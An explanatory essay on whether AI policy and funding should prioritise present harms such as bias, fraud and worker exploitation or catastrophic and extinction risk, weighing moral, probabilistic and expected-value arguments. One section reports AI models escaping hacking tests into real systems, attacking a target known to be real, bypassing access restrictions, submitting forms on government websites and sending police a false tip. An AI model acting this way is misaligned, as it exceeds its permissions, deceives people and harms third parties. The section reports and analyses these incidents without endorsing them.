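# Present AI Harms or Catastrophic AI Risk: Priorities in Policy and Funding

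## The dispute over which AI harms should come first

Governments and charitable funders have limited time and money to spend on artificial intelligence (AI), and people who study the technology disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some would start with the harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of real people), lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. Others would start with the risk of a catastrophe, including human extinction, and many want to address both present harms and catastrophic risk.

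The dispute goes beyond budgets. Many people who prioritize present harms think that talk of extinction makes those harms harder to fix, because it takes up press coverage and parliamentary time. Some suspect AI companies of encouraging such talk for that reason.

### What the harms are

In this debate, bias usually means that a system's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Many American judges use software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica found that, among defendants who committed no new offense, Black defendants had received high scores almost twice as often as white defendants. Crawford and Calo (2016) discussed this result in *Nature*.

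AI also makes old frauds more convincing. In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a case in which a finance employee joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million), and the British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

AI harms workers who build it, as well as those who work under it or lose work to it. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Contributors to *Scientific American* point to workers whose employers use management software that shortchanges them on wages.

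Harm from concentrated power is harder to trace to a particular victim. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards for AI. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, lists Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those who stood beside Trump at the announcement. The firms with the most to lose from binding rules thus agreed to voluntary ones, which is good evidence of their influence. Whether that influence left anyone worse off depends on what a law would have required instead, which nobody can check.

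Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI contributes to death or disruption on a very large scale. This could happen through misuse (such as designing a pathogen), through an accident, or because people lose control of systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Existential risk is the part of this that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and extinction is the main example. The difference matters because a person can find extinction absurd and still worry about an engineered epidemic. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues along roughly these lines that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it ends the species, and that private companies should not have such power over the outcome.

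### Three claims that travel together

Critics of the focus on extinction tend to make three claims together. The moral claim is that present harms deserve priority. The causal claim is that work on catastrophic risk displaces work on present harms. The motive claim is that companies promote talk of extinction to avoid regulation.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal messaging service, makes a moral objection to putting catastrophic risk first. In remarks that Belshaw reposted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to everyone else do not matter until then. This objection would stand even if funding for catastrophic risk took no money from work on present harms and every AI executive were sincere.

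The causal claim can also be true by itself. If honest researchers persuade a foundation to move its grants from bias to loss of control, displacement has happened without any company plotting it. If loss of control is the larger danger, the foundation also chose well, and the moral claim is false.

If a leaked memo showed that a company had paid for extinction warnings to block a privacy bill, it would prove the claim about motive. But lawmakers might have ignored the warnings and passed the bill anyway, and the warnings might still be accurate.

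In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that many people inside AI companies believe their own warnings. He still thinks a decade of such talk has made those companies richer and more powerful, because each new alarm brings in more venture capital. His argument is about the effects of the warnings and doesn't depend on bad motives. It is also a guess, since Marcus offers no evidence that investors paid because of the alarms, and they had plenty of other reasons to buy into a fast-growing industry.

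The motive claim has two versions, and people switch between them. The first is that warnings of doom help sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises extraordinary power, and Richard Seymour makes the same case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The second is that such warnings help companies avoid regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation, to escape liability under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it.

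The voluntary standards of September 2026 fit Gebru's account, but other events fit it less well. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They would be unlikely to ask for this if they simply wanted the government to stay away, though they might if they wanted a say in its plans.

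A milder version of the argument does not assume bad faith. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp observe that extinction is a convenient risk for a business to worry about, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. Privacy and labor laws, by contrast, cost businesses money now.

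### From 2016 to autumn 2026

Crawford and Calo published their *Nature* article in October 2016, after helping to organize a series of White House workshops on AI. They pointed out that hospitals and courtrooms were already using AI systems, yet nobody had agreed on how to measure the lasting effects on the people subject to them. They called this a blind spot. Meanwhile, public debate had focused mostly on hypothetical situations, especially a superintelligence that destroys humanity and a driverless car that must choose whom to kill.

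Crawford and Calo illustrated what they thought researchers were missing with a program that predicted complications from pneumonia. It advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always put these patients straight into intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. Catching the error required knowing how the hospital worked, and Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for much more research of that kind. They claimed that hypothetical fears drew researchers' attention away from present harms, but did not suggest that companies had planted those fears. They offered no count to support their impression that hypotheticals dominated the debate.

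The dispute became a public fight in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. It raises propaganda and the automation of jobs before it raises the loss of control of civilization in the same paragraph, though people remember it as a letter about runaway machines. Its demands include watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

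The first footnote of the open letter calling for a pause on AI development cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. On March 31 four of the paper's authors replied through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They supported the letter's proposal for watermarks but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted the agenda to include the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* directs regulators toward transparency, accountability and labor practices. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring "active harms" was a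 privilege some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power deeply concerning, listed the laws it had supported on such matters, and described the two sets of problems as "not mutually exclusive challenges".

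On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Altman had not signed the pause letter and had criticized its lack of technical detail, yet the new statement was only 22 words long. The contrast gives some support to the motive claim, since a pause would have delayed OpenAI by six months and the statement committed it to nothing. But the motive claim doesn't explain why academics with no product to sell also signed.

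The dispute resurfaced in autumn 2026 after warnings from inside AI companies. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also called current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

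Marcus, Seymour, Gebru and Serazio all made the criticisms described above in the month that followed. The science writer Philip Ball joined them with *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), which treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

### Who holds which view

Journalists often sort people in this dispute into two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe both stereotypes in order to challenge them. In these stereotypes, the ethics camp cares about social harms, attributes them to social causes and dismisses recent AI progress as hype, while the safety camp cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

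Bristow and colleagues find that some of the disagreement is real. One side expects AI to escape human control eventually, while the other considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Many who worry about extinction want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while their critics give more weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Even so, Bristow and colleagues find that both groups doubt that AI companies are committed to acting responsibly, want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals.

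Individuals are even harder to sort. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", is close to the ethics stereotype. Bender translates the companies' use of "AI" as "venture capitalists, please give us money" in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Marcus agrees with Bender that extinction talk does damage, but he expects superintelligence eventually and signed the pause letter in 2023. Many other signatories said in later interviews that existential risk was not their main worry.

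AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously but puts present ones first. The political writer Nicholas Grossman takes much the same position in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026). He grants existential risk "some attention" but calls apocalyptic fantasies a useful distraction for opponents of regulation. Optimists, including many technology executives, expect AI to solve far more problems than it creates.

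Others reject the choice between present and future harms. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in the Biden White House, co-signed a statement on AI harms in 2023, as did Gebru. VentureBeat reported that Nelson then cited a policy working group's view that both neglected present harms and uncertain future ones need urgent attention. That is nearly the Future of Life Institute's position, although Nelson is on the other side of the supposed divide. This view doesn't settle what to fund, since two urgent problems can still compete for one grant.

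### Why "present" and "speculative" are poor labels

Several of the harms called present are partly forecasts. Some workers have already lost jobs to AI, but most people are moved by fear of what comes next, and the pause letter was asking about the future when it asked whether to automate away all the jobs. Much of the worry about concentrated power also concerns what the companies might do with it later. Bristow and colleagues object to "near term" for a different reason. Bias and inequality will last for as long as anyone can foresee, and the phrase can make those who care about them sound shortsighted.

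"Long term" is also a poor name for the other side's concerns, because Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. "Safety" is too narrow a term if it refers only to extinction, because it then excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match.

Concern about catastrophic risk also has some evidence behind it. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, supported Coxon by pointing to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without being instructed to. The Future of Life Institute's staff cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers got a model built for drug discovery to generate new biochemical weapons instead. These are observations of behavior and capability, and several further steps would have to follow before extinction. Marcus focuses on the last step and complains that nobody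 has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being.

Deciding how much to spend on a documented harm also requires some forecasting. ProPublica showed how one kind of risk score affected defendants. A funder choosing between that problem and another would also want to know how many more courts will buy such software and whether funding would change how they use it.

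## Arguments from probability, evidence and justice for putting present harms first

Since both kinds of danger involve some forecasting, critics need a better reason for putting present harms first than the fact that they are present. Their first argument is that extinction is too unlikely to guide policy. Their second is that nobody can estimate how likely it is, whereas researchers can measure present harms and check whether a remedy works. Their third is that people who suffer injustice now have a prior claim on help. Critics often combine these arguments, but the first two conflict, because anyone who thinks the probability is unknowable has no basis for calling it low.

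### Is extinction too unlikely to matter?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, responded to the extinction statement of May 2023. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so not everyone inside the companies promotes talk of extinction.) They accept that AI could kill millions, for instance if someone put a flawed system in charge of nuclear weapons. But they doubt that a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any mental task, would wipe out humanity. They argue that this kind of extinction depends on several developments that have not happened and probably won't for the foreseeable future. They also argue that governments have limited money and attention, and rightly spend little of either on very unlikely disasters such as asteroid strikes. They conclude that extinction by AI deserves some research but should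 not be a global priority.

Richards and colleagues defend the first premise by looking at how one species drives another extinct, whether by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation all ran without human labor. It could hunt people only if somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. They call these steps checkpoints, at which people would see the danger coming and could intervene.

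This argument works well against the scenario of an AI that plans to outlive humanity, but less well against that of a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, since an epidemic doesn't require automated mines. Checkpoints also help only if someone is watching them and has the power to act, and many people who worry about catastrophe want funding for that kind of oversight.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar ranking by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organizations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology. Before a company let an AI make important decisions, the system would have to perform well on smaller ones. A robot that stole paperclips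 because its owner wanted them quickly would never be trusted with important decisions. If AI is normal in this sense, they argue, discrimination, job loss, inequality and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe.

That conclusion depends heavily on its condition being true. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. They could be right about the median even if there were a one-in-twenty chance of something much worse.

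In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday and dismissed warnings of extinction as fearmongering. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. NASA managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. After the *Challenger* shuttle exploded in 1986, killing seven people, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. For a risk to the whole species, Price takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the chance we could safely ignore.

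The comparison is loose, because aviation has a rate per flight and Price does not say whether the limit for AI applies to each new model, each year or the whole century. Still, on any reading, a person who wants to ignore the risk has to be extraordinarily confident that it is tiny, and Richards and colleagues do not show that it is. Their asteroid example weakens their argument, because governments that spend little on asteroids are relying on an estimate of the risk, and nobody has an estimate of that quality for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen.

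A standard objection to Price's principle, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can demand anything by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Richards and colleagues make the same point with infinities. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite loss, so extinction would always outrank every other problem. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but the answer is only as reliable as those estimates. The principle also concerns which risks we may ignore, not which should come first, so Richards and colleagues, who want some research on extinction, could accept most of it.

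### An unknown probability is not a low one

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are nearly worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to the people affected. Insurers can justify a price using past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Nor is there a theory, like the physics astronomers use, that predicts how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and in one large tournament, estimates from well-informed forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

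A good track record would not show whether a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million, which exaggerates the risk ten-thousandfold. They disagree only about the rarest 1% of events, and even there the scoring penalty is small. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of grading forecasts, their average scores differ by about ε², where ε is the 1% floor. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two forecasters apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million.

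Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters exaggerate the risk, though the calculation does not show this. They suspect it partly because people who believe AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

The case for working on present harms looks much stronger by comparison, because people can measure these harms and check whether a fix worked, which they can't do with extinction. For example, a widely used program from the health software company Epic was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A hospital can count the patients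 the program missed, change the software and count again.

But many other harms on the critics' list are harder to measure than this one. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that we know strikingly little about how criminals use AI, and that the main public database of AI incidents draws on news stories, so it contains only what reporters found newsworthy. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust, which is on their list of harms that would matter more than catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people, has an obvious stake in the argument, but it is right on this point.

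An unreliable estimate of extinction risk would not show that the risk is low, even if every present harm were easy to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when further research might show that it is really zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved the doubt. By this definition, a risk being speculative is a reason to investigate it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for more research on AI risks.

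They contrast YR4 with nuclear war, where they think more observation would help much less. The AI Futures Project rejects the contrast, arguing that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war and that new facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, could change their estimates a lot. The group also recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed warnings of a COVID pandemic as resting on unproven assumptions. It concedes that this example turned out badly and that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. We can't infer from one pandemic how often speculative warnings come true, but COVID does show that acting as if an uncertain danger doesn't exist is also risky.

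Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk, because a mistake could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI, because restrictions take away freedom. Both can be right, because they are discussing different decisions. A government needs little evidence to study a danger, protect whistleblowers or require companies to report accidents, but much more to ban a model. Narayanan and Kapoor support the first three measures, and the AI Futures Project calls the pair "maybe 75% allies".

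The remaining quarter is a real conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available, so that no company or government controls them all, and they oppose most attempts to limit who can have them. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on their essay on probabilities reasonably asked how they could know that, if the subject is as uncertain as they say. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their case against restrictions does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

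### How speculative is the risk after 2026?

Events in 2026 tested some of these claims. Anthropic checks its models' hacking skills by having them attack practice targets. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and several models gained unauthorized access to real systems. These included Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models.

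To test whether the model had attacked only because it took everything for an exercise, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. But the models never strayed from their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. None coordinated with other AI agents or tried to hide the evidence. The models misbehaved to complete an assigned task and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own.

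The company then built a filter that blocks a model in real time if it tries to escape a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. More cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. The company was judging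 its own product, though it published a transcript from one break-in so that outsiders could build on its analysis.

The incidents are better evidence about control than about capability. Breaking into a real system takes some skill, but the software flaw in the October report was basic, and none of the reports describes anything close to catastrophic damage.

Given this evidence, loss of control can no longer be called purely hypothetical, at least on a small scale. The evidence also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that a system that broke rules to complete a task would be shut down and redesigned immediately. Anthropic instead added monitoring, restricted internet access during tests and kept selling Claude. But none of the evidence shows a model seeking power for itself or a way to kill everyone. Extinction is still speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because the true risk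 might be zero.

Deliberate misuse is less speculative. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that organizations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold back attackers. They also say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restricting the best ones gains little time. They would use that time to strengthen the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids.

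### A skeptical paper one year later

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that warnings of extinction have no empirical support. The paper, dated November 30, 2025, finds none of the three things that such warnings usually assume: an AI that keeps improving itself without people, an AI with strategic awareness of its own, and misalignment (behavior that goes against what people intend) that has become impossible to fix. El Louadi adds that progress has followed a smooth curve, with no sudden acceleration, and concludes that governments should concentrate on lost jobs, bias and concentrated power.

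El Louadi writes that standard techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year. That record on misalignment looks less reassuring since July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real systems. However, the company's failure to prevent these incidents does not show that they were impossible to prevent.

The evidence on strategic awareness is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control of AI, had already acknowledged in 2025 that leading models showed some deceptive behavior. But in the break-ins, no model hid what it had done or pursued an aim beyond its exercise.

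None of the incidents involved an AI improving itself, so they don't affect the claim about self-improvement. But the smooth curve supports that claim less than El Louadi supposes. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* is one of the paper's two main targets, also predicts no sudden break. It expects AI to speed up its own development along a continuous curve that eventually becomes very steep, and such a curve could look ordinary for years. El Louadi concedes that data through 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

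Some of the paper's evidence was weak from the start. El Louadi argues that research is yielding less and less, citing annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%. El Louadi also treats sixty years without runaway self-improvement as strong evidence against it. For most of those years no computer could do any AI research, so it could not have happened.

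The paper's table complicates its advice. It lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as an observed harm, although that figure is a forecast. It also rates concentrated power as hard to address, which is a reason to give it lower priority if tractability counts, as El Louadi says it should.

### Do people already harmed have a prior claim?

The last argument is that people who suffer a wrong now have a stronger claim on help than people who merely face a risk, regardless of how likely extinction is. AI systems already wrong particular people, many of whom are poor or face discrimination in other ways, so governments and funders should help them first. Meredith Whittaker makes this kind of argument when she objects to waiting until a threat reaches the most privileged.

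People behave as if the second premise were true. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that strangers will send money for one sick girl's operation, but hardly anyone donates when hospitals decline because of lower taxes and a few more patients die. Ethicists call the girl an identified life and the patients statistical lives. In *Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) found that people respond more to identified victims mainly because rescuers can save a large share of those at risk. This explains the behavior but doesn't justify it, because a life is not worth more when fewer other people are in danger.

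Some philosophers have a better defense in contractualism, the view that we should compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them up. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends a version that discounts each complaint by the chance that the harm will happen. If a government could either free one person jailed because of a faulty face match or cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, the prisoner's complaint would be far stronger than anyone else's. The prisoner would therefore come first, even though cutting the risk for eight billion people would save 8,000 lives on average.

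Most people would find 8,000 deaths too many to accept for one release. If complaints could never be added together, a health service would also have to rescue one trapped miner before paying for a vaccine that would save thousands of children, each of whom had only a small chance of dying. It is more plausible that an identified victim's claim carries extra weight but that enough small risks can outweigh it. How much extra weight it carries is a moral judgment on which philosophers disagree.

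The distinction between identified and statistical lives does not match the one between present harms and catastrophe, because present harms also have victims nobody can identify yet. ProPublica found defendants whom a risk score had misjudged, but nobody can name those it will misjudge next year. A law against deepfakes mostly protects people who do not yet know they will be targeted. Concern for identified victims therefore supports appeals and compensation for past harm more directly than it supports most new regulation.

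Priorities also depend on who is responsible for a harm. A court that relies on a biased score is treating defendants unjustly and should stop, regardless of how likely extinction is. The same is true of an employer whose software underpays workers. But a foundation that had no part in either wrong does not have the same duty. It may still give extra weight to people who are badly off, as many ethical theories recommend, though these people would also have the least protection in an epidemic or a long power failure.

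People at risk of catastrophe can also complain of injustice, because AI companies expose everyone to whatever danger their models carry without asking permission. Jacob Coxon accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, and he thought this was already wrong, even if no catastrophe follows.

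## Comparing interventions by expected value

A court has a duty to stop using a biased score, but a foundation that has wronged nobody still has to choose which programs to fund. The usual tool for that choice is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Governments use it to compare road barriers with cleaner air, and a foundation can use it to compare a program against fraud with one against AI catastrophe. That comparison is hard because nobody has measured how much a catastrophe program lowers the risk.

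### Benefit per dollar

The comparison rests on one formula:

benefit per dollar = (harm at stake × reduction in its probability or frequency) ÷ cost

An expected value estimate can use the probability of a disaster that can happen only once, but frequency makes more sense for a harm like fraud that happens every day. A program breaks even when each dollar spent yields one dollar of benefit.

The severity of extinction is only one of the three numbers needed for the comparison, so it can't show by itself that preventing extinction should come first. If no grant can change the probability of extinction, the benefit of funding is zero however bad extinction would be. Likewise, the fact that biased software affects millions of people doesn't show that a grant would reduce the harm.

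The relevant measure is the reduction in risk that the next dollar buys, which depends on what others have already funded. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ruins humanity's prospects. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater would halve the second. Whichever program comes first cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The other then cuts it from 0.5% to 0.25%, so it achieves half as much for the same money.

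A funder can therefore believe that extinction is by far the bigger problem and still give the next grant to fraud prevention, or the reverse.

### A $100 million example

Suppose the US government has $100 million to spend on reducing either AI extinction risk or fraud. To compare deaths with dollars, its agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average.

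At $13 million per life, the deaths of 330 million Americans would cost about $4.3 quadrillion. The AI program would break even if it cut the probability of extinction by about 2.3 in 100 million. If fraud costs $20 billion a year, the fraud program would break even by preventing 0.5% of one year's losses.

Current official figures barely change either result. The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which lowers the AI program's break-even point to about 2.1 in 100 million. The FBI recorded more than $17.7 billion in losses from cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. With that figure, the fraud program would have to prevent about 0.56% of a year's losses to break even.

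A program aimed only at fraud that uses AI would have to prevent a much larger share of losses. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) reports that losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI came to $893 million, so the share would be 11%. SecureWorld calls that total a minimum, which is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a voice on the phone was synthetic.

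The result depends far more on the value assigned to a life than on the exact population. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, describes how the judge Richard Posner priced human extinction at only $600 trillion. Posner started from $50,000 per life, based on what people pay to avoid very unlikely deaths, and doubled the total as a crude allowance for future generations. At $50,000 per life, without the doubling, the AI program would have to cut the probability of extinction by about 6 in a million, nearly 300 times as much as at the official value. Official values usually come from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Applying them to the AI program assumes that people would pay at the same rate to remove a risk thousands of times smaller.

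Breaking even shows only that a program is worth its cost. To rank the two, the government also needs to estimate what each would achieve. If the fraud program prevented 2% of a year's losses, it would save $354 million. For the AI program, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many such estimates, quotes this one in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). If the chance is proportional to spending, $100 million would have a one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe, which would be worth about $4.7 billion.

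A skeptic might answer that the AI program will probably do nothing, or that it could make matters worse. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the example of asteroid deflection technology, which could also send an asteroid toward Earth. Some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions on AI development could backfire too. The table assumes that if the AI program backfires, it raises the risk by one in a million.

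| Program | Chance it works | Chance it backfires | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100% | 0% | $354 million | $3.54 |
| AI | 100% | 0% | $4.7 billion | $47 |
| AI | 10% | 0% | $469 million | $4.69 |
| AI | 5% | 0% | $234 million | $2.34 |
| AI | 10% | 8% | $94 million | $0.94 |
| AI | 10% | 12% | −$94 million | −$0.94 |

The AI program has the higher expected value even with a 90% chance of achieving nothing. It loses that advantage if its chance of working is less than about 7.6 percentage points above its chance of backfiring. Doubts about whether safety work might do harm therefore weaken the case for it more than doubts about whether it will do much good.

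The fraud program could also fail. A 50% chance of failure would halve its expected benefit, although a trial at a few banks would give the government some warning.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At that rate, an American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

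Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then discount it by 7% a year, as if the government paid everything at the start and the benefit came only after ten years. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. At the current official value of a life, the discounted benefit would be about $1.3 trillion.

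The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by considering all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and judging it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is an intuition about a very small number, but there is some room for error because the package would still break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points.

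Their result also supports AI spending less strongly than pandemic spending. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, while most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley show that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making another outbreak like COVID-19 less likely, and we can roughly estimate from history how often such outbreaks happen. There is no such record for the AI portion, which on their assumptions would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000 to break even.

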